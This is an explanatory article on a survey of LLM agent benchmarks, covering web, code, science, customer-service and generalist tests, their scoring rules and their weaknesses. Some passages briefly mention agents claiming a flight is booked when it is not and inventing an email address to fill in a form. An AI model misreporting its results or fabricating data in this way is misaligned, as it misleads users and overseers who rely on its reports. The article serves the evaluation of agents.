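# Asaf Yehudai's survey of benchmarks for specialised and general-purpose AI agents

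## The survey and the early tests it starts from

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. It may search a website, edit a program or change a booking. Researchers measure how well agents do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every agent attempts under the same scoring rule. By 2025 there were dozens of benchmarks. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025) review them in *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* ("LLM" stands for large language model). Their main observation is that benchmarks are becoming more realistic, harder and more often updated.

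Asaf Yehudai and seven co-authors work at IBM Research, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Yale. They posted the survey as a preprint in March 2025 for people who build agents, people who deploy them in a particular field, people who design benchmarks, and AI researchers who want to know what agents can do and what risks they carry. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) is the heavily revised version, published in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It keeps the main observation and adds a comparison of representative benchmarks along five dimensions, an account of the literature search, a section on limitations and a list of recommended benchmarks.

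### How the authors chose their benchmarks

The authors searched Google Scholar, the ACL Anthology, Hugging Face's paper listings and the preprint server arXiv for phrases such as "LLM agent evaluation" and "web agent benchmark". Starting from highly cited results, they followed citations to both older and newer work. They included papers that introduced a new benchmark, an evaluation framework or a significant advance in method, and excluded those that mainly proposed a new agent or only tested language models on fixed, non-interactive question sets. They judged quality mainly by acceptance at a leading conference, though influential preprints could also qualify. Finally, they discussed their selection with specialists, including the creators of leading benchmarks. This probably caught omissions, but those creators have a stake in which benchmarks a survey treats as leading.

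Most of the limits that Yehudai and co-authors acknowledge would apply to any review of a fast-moving field. The survey covers the field at one point in time, gives little space to some niche approaches, and describes each benchmark briefly, so readers who want detail will need the original papers. Yehudai and co-authors also acknowledge that their list of gaps for future research involves interpretation, and they promise to keep a public repository up to date.

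In choosing benchmarks, Yehudai and colleagues "prioritized works that illustrate key trends", which makes their sample weak evidence that those trends exist. The survey includes a diagram that sorts benchmarks into families, but it does not count how many appeared each year or how many belong to each type, and it does not report how many papers the search found or excluded. The 2026 edition's case for growing realism relies on WebArena for web agents and on SWE-bench, which draws on real bug reports, for software. Its case for frequent updating relies on the SWE-bench family and on successive versions of a leaderboard for function calling, the skill of invoking software tools correctly. The 2025 edition also relies on examples, though it has more of them. The trends may well be real, but the evidence for them comes from the histories of particular benchmarks, so those histories need checking.

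### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model alone can only reply with text. To book the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Chicago on Friday morning, it needs software, called a harness or scaffold, that passes on the user's request, runs a flight search when the model's output calls for one, feeds back the results, and keeps a record of the steps so far. The harness repeats this process until the attempt succeeds or fails. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The same model may therefore score differently in two harnesses. The 2026 edition of the survey, unlike the 2025 one, calls for tests that vary the model and the harness separately.

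In the 2025 edition, Yehudai and colleagues divide a benchmark into three elements. The tasks define what the agent should achieve, such as buying a particular ticket. The environment is where the agent works, perhaps a copy of an airline's website with a simulated customer and a set of company rules. The metric turns the result into a score, and it can easily be wrong. An agent may say that the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation, so Anthropic defines the outcome as the final state of the environment, whatever the agent's message. Comparing that state with the correct one is called state match, which can also produce a misleading score. On a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a test with simulated customers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the scoring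 rule counted this as a failure.

The survey's 2026 edition separates static environments from dynamic ones. In a static environment, the agent might see recorded pages from an earlier flight booking and have to predict the next click. If it picks Saturday instead of Friday, it loses a point, but the next page still shows Friday's flights. Such tests are cheap to run at scale, but they don't show how errors accumulate. In a dynamic environment, which may be live or simulated, the agent's actions determine what it sees next. If it picks Saturday, it sees Saturday's flights and, unless it notices the mistake, buys the wrong ticket.

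Benchmarks also become less useful over time through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between good systems. It is contaminated when its tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data, which lets the model recall an answer it should have had to work out.

### Web: MiniWoB and WebShop

The survey's history of web agents begins with MiniWoB, which grew out of a platform called *World of Bits*. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) created the platform to move research on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from simulated games to tasks from the Internet. Their agents used low-level mouse and keyboard actions. They received each page both as pixels and as its document object model, the tree of buttons, text fields and other elements from which a browser draws the page.

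Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) objected in *WebShop* that MiniWoB involved no long chain of decisions across different pages, and that building everything out of clicks and keystrokes made it hard to scale up. MiniWoB could test whether an agent could operate a form, but it gave the agent little chance to compare options across pages.

WebShop was their answer: a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products scraped from Amazon and 12,087 shopping instructions written by crowd workers. The agent types a search, opens products, compares them, selects options such as size or colour, and clicks "Buy". A program then computes a reward between 0 and 1:

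reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price within limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The paper's example is a request for black-and-blue sneakers, good in the rain, with puffy soles, under 90 dollars. The request contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys a suitable pair within budget but doesn't select the colour gets three quarters of the full reward, assuming a full type match. Only a reward of 1 counts as success, but an agent can get it with a different product from the one the instruction's writer had in mind.

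The best agent in 2022 succeeded on 28.7% of WebShop's instructions, against 9.6% for a rule that searched for the exact text of the instruction and bought the first result. Human experts reached 59.6%. That figure is an imperfect ceiling because the "experts" were the best seven of 13 trained crowd workers, some workers lacked patience for the task, and the humans used the full web pages while the models got a stripped-down text version. Agents trained in WebShop performed about as well on amazon.com and ebay.com, which is some evidence that the skill carried over to the real web. But the store had only four types of page, its search engine always returned the same results for the same query, and the episode ended when the agent clicked "Buy". WebShop didn't test whether an agent could work across several sites or handle a return.

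In the 2025 edition, Yehudai and colleagues list WebShop under "static datasets", which seems wrong. The agent's query determines which products appear and its clicks determine which page comes next, so WebShop is a dynamic environment by the 2026 edition's definition. The same goes for MiniWoB. Small interactive simulations came first, and Mind2Web, the survey's standard example of a static web benchmark, followed in 2023, so web benchmarks did not progress neatly from static to dynamic. Between 2017 and 2022, the simulations became larger and their content more realistic.

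### Code: HumanEval and MBPP

The early code tests HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) each give a model a short problem and check whether the program it writes works. The survey excludes fixed question sets with no interactive component, so neither would qualify as an agent benchmark, and both appear as background. Code benchmarks have become more realistic since 2021 partly because what they test has changed, from models that write a function to agents that work on a software project.

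*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems built at OpenAI to test Codex, a model trained on public code. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. An average of 7.7 unit tests (small automatic checks) per problem determine whether the model's version is correct. The problems vary widely in difficulty. A 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 90% chance of writing a correct function to add one to every number in a list, a 17% chance for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance for one that undoes a simple scrambling of a text.

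Running the code was an improvement over comparing its text with a reference solution, because many different programs do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on a standard measure of textual similarity to the reference.

They also popularised a way of scoring repeated attempts, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it they generated n programs per problem (200 in their experiments), counted the number c that passed the tests, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

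pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random draw of k contains no correct program. With 10 correct programs out of 200, a problem contributes 5% at k = 1 and about 41% at k = 10. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues treated repeated sampling as an approximation of how programmers try something, find a bug and try again. The approximation is loose because a programmer reads the error message before the next attempt, while each of the hundred samples is generated without feedback from the others, and somebody still needs the unit tests to identify a correct program.

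*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a set of 974 problems that an entry-level programmer could solve. The test set contains 500 of them. According to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, MBPP emphasises loops and conditions more than HumanEval does and describes its problems in plainer language, but HumanEval became the de facto standard.

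Both teams worried about contamination. Chen and colleagues wrote every HumanEval problem by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from one programming-contest site. Maarten Bosma, who created the MBPP dataset, checked the training data for copies of it. Contamination is harder to control after a benchmark is published, because anyone can repost the tasks. *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) reports that a search of one training set for exact copies found only one HumanEval problem and none from the MBPP test set, but exact matching cannot detect reworded problems.

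Neither benchmark could show whether a system can navigate a large codebase, find the file that contains a bug, or fix the bug without breaking something else.

### Science: ScienceQA and QASPER

*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, a set of about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions, some of which require reading an image as well as text. Most come with a lecture and an explanation of the answer, included to test whether models do better when they have to explain their answers. Producing explanations improved results slightly, by 1.20% for GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt and by 3.99% for UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained further on the task. ScienceQA tests knowledge and reasoning, but the model never chooses its own questions or gathers evidence.

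QASPER is closer to what scientists do. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021), by Pradeep Dasigi, Arman Cohan (later a co-author of the survey) and colleagues, collects questions that readers asked about a paper after seeing only its title and abstract. This design avoids questions that reuse the answer's wording, which people tend to write when they have the answer in front of them. *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022) reports that the dataset has 5,049 questions on 1,585 papers about language processing, with 7,993 answers, 810 of which mark the question as unanswerable from the paper.

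QASPER's questions are still hard for simple search methods. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (October 2026), a study of document search, ordinary keyword search ranked a correct paragraph first for only 22.7% of the QASPER questions that the study kept. Of all the questions kept, 43% drew on more than one paragraph. But QASPER tests only part of a scientific agent's work. It supplies the right paper, so a system doesn't have to search the literature, design an experiment or run one.

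### Conversation: MultiWOZ and ABCD

For conversational agents, such as those in customer service, Yehudai and colleagues point to collections of dialogues produced by crowd workers. MultiWOZ, from 2018, covers several domains and takes its name from the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person plays the part of the machine. The Action-Based Conversations Dataset (ABCD), from 2021, adds company policies, which set out a different sequence of actions for each of 55 user intents, or reasons for getting in touch. It contains over 10,000 conversations between customers and service staff.

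A common way to test an agent on such material is to cut a conversation off at some point, show the agent everything up to there, and compare its next step with what the person did. This environment is static, so it has the weakness described above. For example, the clerk in a transcript might ask a passenger who wants a refund for their name first. If the agent asks for the booking number first, a strict comparison counts an error, even if either order would have led to the same refund. The passenger's next line is also fixed, so the test cannot show how a real passenger would have reacted to a different question, or whether the agent would eventually have paid the refund.

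## Realistic tests for four kinds of specialised agent, 2023 to early 2025

### Web: recorded pages and working sites

Designers of web benchmarks, like designers of dialogue tests, could either record what a person did and ask the agent to predict it, or let the agent act. Mind2Web and WebArena, published a month apart in 2023, took the first and second approaches respectively.

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) built *Mind2Web* to test agents on real websites instead of simplified simulations. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to propose tasks on 137 popular sites and carry them out while a tool saved every page and action. They collected 2,350 tasks, averaging 7.3 actions each. Each action pairs an element on the page, such as a button, with an operation (click, type or select). The agent receives the task, a saved page and the earlier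 actions, and must predict the next action. It gets the step right only if both the element and the operation match the reference.

Mind2Web scores each step separately and always supplies the correct history, so an error at one step doesn't affect the next. A high score per step can therefore be mistaken for a high chance of completing the whole task. If steps are independent and an agent can't recover from a mistake, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95^20). It would complete a seven-step task, which is close to the Mind2Web average, about 70% of the time.

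Deng and colleagues also report a whole-task score, which counts a task only if every step is right, so their results reflect some of this. But a recording can't show how the agent behaves after its own mistake. It might notice the error and go back, which would make the whole-task score too low, or it might get lost on an unfamiliar page and make several more mistakes, which would make the score per step too high.

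Scoring agents against recordings also penalises them for correct actions that differ from the recorded ones. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a task fails as soon as the agent takes a valid path that nobody recorded, although they try to accept equivalent elements on the same page. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which introduces a web agent, gives an example in which the agent clicked on a text field before typing in it, while the reference went straight to typing. This complaint seems fair, although the agent's developers have an interest in explaining away its errors.

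For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working websites of four types: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing a shop's content. They chose these types after reviewing about 200 examples from their own browser histories, and filled the sites with data from real ones. They also added tools such as a map and a copy of Wikipedia. The sites run on the tester's own machines, and a script resets them to the same starting state, which is impossible on the live web. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so many differ only in details such as a name or a site.

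WebArena scores agents on the result, so they can take any route to it. If the task is a question, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference, sometimes using GPT-4 to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. If the task is to change something, a program inspects the site. For example, when the task is to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York, the program checks that the latest post is in the New York section and contains the words "a car in NYC". Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the agent passes by saying so.

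This is a better test of whether an agent can do the job, but the checks can still be too loose. A post reading "I sold a car in NYC" would pass both. The program also checks only what its author thought of, so an agent could damage something else and still pass.

### Which web benchmarks are static?

In the survey's 2025 edition, Yehudai and colleagues describe web benchmarks as moving from static datasets to dynamic tests. They class WebVoyager as static and WebLINX as dynamic, but the benchmarks' original papers show that both labels are wrong.

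*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 643 tasks across 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. The agent sees screenshots with numbered boxes around the buttons and fields. Because flight prices and news change, only 22.3% of the tasks have a fixed set of correct answers, so either people or GPT-4V, a model that can read images, must judge whether the agent succeeded. GPT-4V judges from the final screenshots and the agent's answer, and it agreed with the human judges 85.3% of the time. That makes it useful for inexpensive testing, but the remaining disagreement is enough to obscure small differences between agents. He and colleagues also had to leave out sites that require a login or proof that the visitor is human.

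*WebLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024) contains 2,337 recorded demonstrations on 155 real sites, with an average of 43 turns each. Trained annotators made the recordings in pairs, with one giving instructions by chat and the other controlling the browser. The model predicts the next action from the recording so far, and a program measures how similar the prediction is to what the annotator did. For a click, the score is the area where the predicted and correct elements overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. Choosing a button that lies entirely inside the correct element and has half its area earns 0.5. This rule is less strict than Mind2Web's, but because the model works from recordings, its actions never change the page.

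Lù and colleagues did not score whole tasks because the user's goal in their conversations develops as the chat goes on, so there is no single end state to check from the start. Using recordings, they could study this kind of dialogue with real people, but they could not see how those people would have responded to the agent.

The 2026 edition corrects the mistake without drawing attention to the change. Yehudai and colleagues now describe WebVoyager as an online evaluation, mention WebLINX only for its multi-turn dialogue, and place WebShop among the early simulations. The mistake may have come from another IBM Research team's paper, *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), which used the same grouping five months before the survey's first edition. Mind2Web and WebArena came out in June and July 2023, and WebVoyager and WebLINX in January and February 2024, so researchers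 were building recorded and interactive tests at the same time, for different purposes.

### Web agents and company rules

A web agent can complete a task in a way that its user or employer would never accept. Levy and colleagues point out that in earlier benchmarks an agent could invent an email address to fill in a form and still get full marks. Their benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, adds rules to about 235 tasks. Most of these are on WebArena's software-project site, and the rest are on its shop-management site and in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records.

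The organisation's policies, such as never deleting a record, take priority over the user's preferences, such as asking permission before submitting a new form. The instructions for the task come last. An agent may ask the user for guidance, which matters because many of the rules require consent. In 150 of the tasks, Levy and colleagues set the number of rules at three, 10 or 17 to see whether agents lose track of them.

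Their main measure is Completion under Policy:

Completion under Policy = task completion × (1 if there were no violations, otherwise 0)

Suppose a user asks the agent to open a new issue on the project site and has told it always to ask before submitting a form. If the agent submits the form without asking, it scores zero even though it completed the task. The score doesn't distinguish this lapse from deleting a customer's record, so Levy and colleagues also calculate a risk ratio for each type of rule, which is the number of violations divided by the number of policies. They call the risk low up to 5% and high above 15%. An agent that did nothing would probably have a very low risk ratio, so readers need to consider both figures together.

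The 2025 edition of the survey misses most of this. Yehudai and colleagues describe ST-WebAgentBench as mixing static and dynamic elements, then list policy compliance among the areas that web benchmarks still neglect. The 2026 edition correctly presents the benchmark as a test of safety and policy compliance.

### Software: from a bug report to a tested fix

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses real programming problems from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The team started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294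 tasks.

One of them comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reported that Sphinx formatted the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when a particular setting was on. The model gets this report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks, edited the right function, but its patch made the function behave as if the setting were always on. The developers' fix checked the setting first. One of the tests generated documentation with the setting off, so the patch failed.

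That failure shows why SWE-bench runs two kinds of test. Tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it check whether the patch solves the reported problem. Tests that passed both before and after the fix check whether the patch has broken something else. The model has no access to either kind, and its patch must pass both.

In the Sphinx example, SWE-Llama had an easier job than a programmer would, because the team gave it the full contents of the files to change instead of making it find them. An average project in SWE-bench has about 438,000 lines of code in 3,000 files, and the average fix changes 33 lines. Jimenez and colleagues mostly tested models that received a selection of files and wrote a patch in response, and they encouraged others to try agents. SWE-bench became a test of agents when developers built harnesses that let a model search the files, run the code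 and revise its patch.

The full benchmark was expensive to run, and so hard for 2023 models that Jimenez and colleagues worried it might discourage developers of early systems. They therefore made SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks focused on bug fixes. The SWE-bench website describes it as "curated for less costly evaluation".

SWE-bench Verified addresses a different problem, that some of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user complained that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test required a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. Even an excellent programmer would almost certainly have failed that test.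 Other tasks had vague descriptions, or software environments that didn't install reliably and made correct patches fail.

OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three checking each one. If any of the three found a serious problem, OpenAI dropped the task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The process removed 68.3% in total, leaving about 540 tasks. From these, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected 500, including as many of the longest ones as possible.

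This rule surely threw out some good tasks, as OpenAI acknowledges. It also left a set in which fewer than 10% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI benefits from a benchmark on which its models do better, but its explanation is fairly convincing because success rates rose among tasks of similar difficulty. That wouldn't have happened if the reviewers had simply removed the harder ones. Verified did not solve contamination, because the issues and their fixes had been public for years. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

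### Science: four stages of research

No single scientific benchmark has the standing of SWE-bench. Yehudai and colleagues instead divide the field into four stages of research:

- **Ideas.** Si and colleagues (2025) study whether agents can produce research ideas as novel and as good as those of human experts.
- **Experiment design.** AAAR-1.0 tests whether an agent can form a hypothesis, choose suitable methods and set out a procedure.
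- **Code.** CORE-Bench is one of several benchmarks that test whether an agent can write accurate scientific code that runs.
- **Peer review.** Chamoun and colleagues (2024) examine whether an agent's comments on a paper are as substantial as a human reviewer's.

In 2025, the survey listed four benchmarks for the code stage and only one work for each of the other stages, probably because code is easier to score. A computer can run a program and compare its output with a known result, whereas judging whether an idea is original takes an expert, and experts disagree. The 2026 edition adds PaperBench to the code group, alongside CORE-Bench.

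For both benchmarks, getting the code to run can only be part of the job. An agent analysing a drug trial might write a script that compares the wrong two groups of patients but still runs perfectly and produces a plausible number. To catch the mistake, the scoring rule has to check the number or the method behind it. Even then, the test measures how well the agent carries out a study and gives little indication of whether the study was worth doing.

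Some benchmarks cover more than one stage of research. AAAR-1.0 also includes deriving equations, finding weaknesses in papers and criticising reviews. MLGym contains 13 AI research challenges that run from a hypothesis to the analysis of results. DiscoveryWorld covers the most, with 120 tasks in which an agent works through a complete cycle of discovery, though in a virtual world described in text. So far, benchmarks built on real research have tended to test only part of that cycle.

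### Conversation: simulated customers

A transcript contains no answers to questions that the original clerk never asked. τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, replaces the transcript with a language model that plays the customer. Yehudai and colleagues explain that it covers customer service for an airline and for a shop. The agent gets a set of company rules and tools for reading and changing the company's databases. Each task includes private instructions for the simulated customer and specifies the change that the agent should make to the database and any information that the customer should receive.

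An invented airline task shows how these fit together. The simulated customer is instructed to move her Boston to Chicago flight from Friday to Saturday and to find out what the change costs. The airline's rules allow changes for 50 dollars, except on the cheapest tickets, and require the agent to get the customer's agreement first. The customer at first says only that she needs to change a flight. The agent asks for her booking number, looks up the reservation, and sees that her ticket isn't one of the cheapest. It searches for Saturday flights, tells her the price, gets her agreement, and makes the change.

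The scoring program then compares the database with the correct one, in which the customer has a seat on the Saturday flight and has paid 50 dollars. It also checks that the agent told her the price. The order of the agent's questions doesn't affect the score.

An agent that charged the customer without asking for her agreement would still pass state match, because it would leave behind the same database as one that asked. Yehudai and colleagues criticise τ-bench in their 2026 edition for overlooking policy violations and errors in the flow of the dialogue. Completion under Policy, the measure from ST-WebAgentBench, would catch the missing agreement if someone had written a check for that rule.

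τ-bench is also small. Its creators wrote its 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks largely by hand, so a single airline task is worth two percentage points of the airline score. And because the customer is a language model, an agent may sometimes fail through no fault of its own, for example if the customer gives the wrong date.

IntellAgent, from 2025, generates its tests automatically. It takes a description of a company's database and a document containing its policies, and builds a graph of the policies. It then samples several policies and creates an event to which they apply. If it sampled an airline's rules on refunds and group bookings, the event might be a customer who wants to cancel one seat out of six. One language model plays this customer in a conversation with the agent under test, and another reviews the conversation and reports how the agent handled each policy. The developer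 can therefore see which policies the agent handles badly, which τ-bench's pass-or-fail result doesn't show.

Because language models now write the test, play the customer and mark the result, a misreading of the policy could go unnoticed at every stage. The 2026 edition reports that IntellAgent's results correlated strongly with those on τ-bench, which suggests that the generated tests rank agents in roughly the right order. But a benchmark can rank agents correctly and still score them all too high. The evidence also comes from IntellAgent's own creators.

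### Consistency over repeated attempts

An airline needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Pass^k measures this consistency as the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs. It is stricter than pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts and was popularised with HumanEval.

Two agents can have the same average and very different values of pass^k. Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 60% chance on the rest, so it also averages 80%. For four runs:

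Agent A: 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

Agent B: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6⁴ ≈ 56%

The gap widens as the number of runs increases:

| Runs (k) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 4 | 41% | 56% |
| 8 | 17% | 51% |

As k increases, agent A's pass^k falls towards zero, while agent B's never drops below 50%. For any given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when the chance of success is the same on every task. Pass@4 would instead rank A slightly higher, at 99.8% compared with 98.7% for B.

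Testers don't know an agent's true chance of success on a task, so they have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n are all successes. With six successes in eight runs, this gives 15/70, or about 21%, for k = 4. Raising the success rate of 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overestimates on average because it treats a rate from only eight runs as exact.

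Agent B is more useful if the company knows which half of the requests it always gets right, because the company can then give B those requests and leave the rest to its staff. The company could not safely hand over any group of requests to agent A.

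## Tests for general-purpose agents and the 2026 comparison of benchmarks

A general-purpose agent, or generalist agent, is harder to test than one built only to handle refunds, because its users may ask for almost anything. Its success in customer service is little evidence of how well it would handle a spreadsheet. Yehudai and colleagues describe two approaches. Some researchers write new tasks that each require many abilities, while others combine existing benchmarks.

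### GAIA: simple questions that take work

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *GAIA*. They wrote 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious, while other researchers were making benchmarks harder by choosing questions that most people can't answer. One question is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Finding the answer, 90, takes a search and a look at the right page. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly.

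The questions have three levels of difficulty. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and five steps, and Level 2 questions need several tools and about five to ten steps. Level 3 questions can need any number of tools and steps. One Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who looks smaller, find the group of astronauts he trained with, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space and how many minutes he spent there.

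A program marks each answer by comparing it with the single correct one, allowing for small differences in format. This is inexpensive and needs no judge, but it limits GAIA to tasks that end in a short fact. The agent also never has to do anything on a website except click. Mialon and colleagues left out posting comments and booking meetings because they didn't want agents to spam real sites. GAIA therefore tests well whether an agent can find information, but it is a poor test of whether the agent can safely act for its user.

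### Simulated phones, computers and offices

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, built a simulated phone on which agents can send messages and order taxis without affecting real people. It has 12 apps, including email, a calendar and shopping, and 101 tools for using them. Annotators wrote 800 scenarios, and 160 of these are also run in two modified forms, which adds another 320. The first form adds noise, such as failing tools and junk email. The second replaces apps with other agents, which the main agent has to instruct by message. *ARE* (2025), which the survey cites for Gaia2, links this second change to an emerging practice of offering agents in place of ordinary software interfaces.

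Gaia2's main novelty is that its environment can change even when the agent does nothing, whereas in most earlier benchmarks it changes only when the agent acts. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to ask some colleagues who is ordering the cab, and to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The clock keeps running while the model thinks, so a slow model can miss the deadline.

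The scoring program lets the agent look things up any number of times, but every action that changes something must match one in a reference solution. It compares details such as ID numbers exactly and uses a language model to judge free text. On 450 hand-labelled runs, its results matched the labels 98% of the time. A language model used alone matched them 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it passed were real successes. Because the number of changes must also match, an agent that orders the right cab and then a second one fails. The same rule would probably fail an agent that made a mistake in a calendar entry and then corrected it, though a user might not mind.

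OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a whole computer. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, describe its 369 tasks, which include office work, system settings and jobs that require professional software. The agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset to the same starting state. It receives screenshots and a text description of the screen, and uses the mouse and keyboard as a person would.

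In AppWorld, the agent writes code that calls the apps directly. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models, AppWorld has simplified versions of nine apps, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment app Venmo. Its 750 tasks take an average of 9.8 calls to these apps and about 50 lines of code, and a program then checks the final state of the database. An agent that pays the wrong friend in a screen-based test like OSWorld may have planned correctly but clicked the wrong button. AppWorld agents don't click buttons, so the same mistake is more likely to come from the agent's plan or code.

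TheAgentCompany simulates a small software firm in which agents browse internal websites, write code and work with colleagues. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a 2025 survey by Mohammadi, Li and others at the software company SAP, adds that the agents must follow the firm's policies.

### Joining existing benchmarks: AgentBench and HAL

AgentBench (2023), an early example of the second approach, combines interactive environments for operating-system commands, databases, games and household tasks. Mialon and colleagues objected that closed environments like these may measure how well an agent has learned particular software interfaces rather than how well it copes with the real world. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to Gaia2, which Mialon later helped to build. Testers who want agents to take actions with consequences may have to accept a closed environment.

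*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), covers more professional work. It connects nine existing benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service to one system that runs the agents and records their costs. The team made 21,730 runs with nine models, for about $40,000. They found that only two of the nine benchmarks already had results for four or more of these models in the same harness, the software around a model. Readers therefore couldn't tell from most published scores whether one model was better than another or just had a better harness.

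Yehudai and colleagues object that HAL doesn't support testing the same harness in every environment. This is fair if they mean literally every environment, but Kapoor and colleagues did build a generalist harness, with the same tools and prompts throughout, and ran it on τ-bench's airline tasks, a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. An earlier version of their paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), also reports results for this harness on GAIA.

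The generalist harness usually did worse than specialised ones running the same models. The specialised harness won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on the SWE-bench tasks, though the generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24. This result comes from two benchmarks, although Kapoor and colleagues present it as coming from three. They had to discard the specialised harness for τ-bench because its prompt contained examples from the test. On GAIA, the generalist harness produced the two highest scores in the 2025 version of the paper, 64.8% and 64.2%. The best score for a harness designed for web research was 62.8%, with a different model. Generality seems to reduce accuracy a lot on some kinds of work and little or not at all on others.

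Joining benchmarks together may still make the agent's job too easy. Most tests supply only the tools for one kind of task, such as a terminal or a browser, and so reveal what kind of task it is. Real users switch between subjects, so an agent has to choose from a much wider set of tools. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) introduces *General AgentBench* in response to this problem.

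### Why the same agent can't take every test

Bandel, Yehudai and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026), in *Ready For General Agents?*, explain the objection to HAL in more detail. Asaf Yehudai and Michal Shmueli-Scheuer are also authors of the survey. ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, published the post in April 2026. It sorts existing tests into four levels and adds a fifth that doesn't exist yet:

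| Level | What testers can compare | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models on separate skills, with no environment | GSM8K (school mathematics), BFCL (function calling) |
| 2 | Models or agents on one interactive benchmark | τ-bench, AppWorld, WebArena |
| 3 | Models on many benchmarks, each with its own harness | HAL |
| 4 | Agents on many benchmarks, through one fixed interface | Harbor, BrowserGym |
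| 5 | Any agent on any benchmark, through the agent's usual interface | None |

The post puts HAL at level 3 on the grounds that HAL can't run the same agent on different benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues' generalist harness shows that this claim is too strong.

The main obstacle to level 5 is that benchmarks use different interfaces. In τ-bench, an agent receives a message and responds with a reply or a tool call. In WebArena, it clicks, scrolls or presses keys, and in a terminal benchmark it enters commands. An agent built for one of these interfaces can't use the others unless testers write software to translate between them, and their choices may affect the score.

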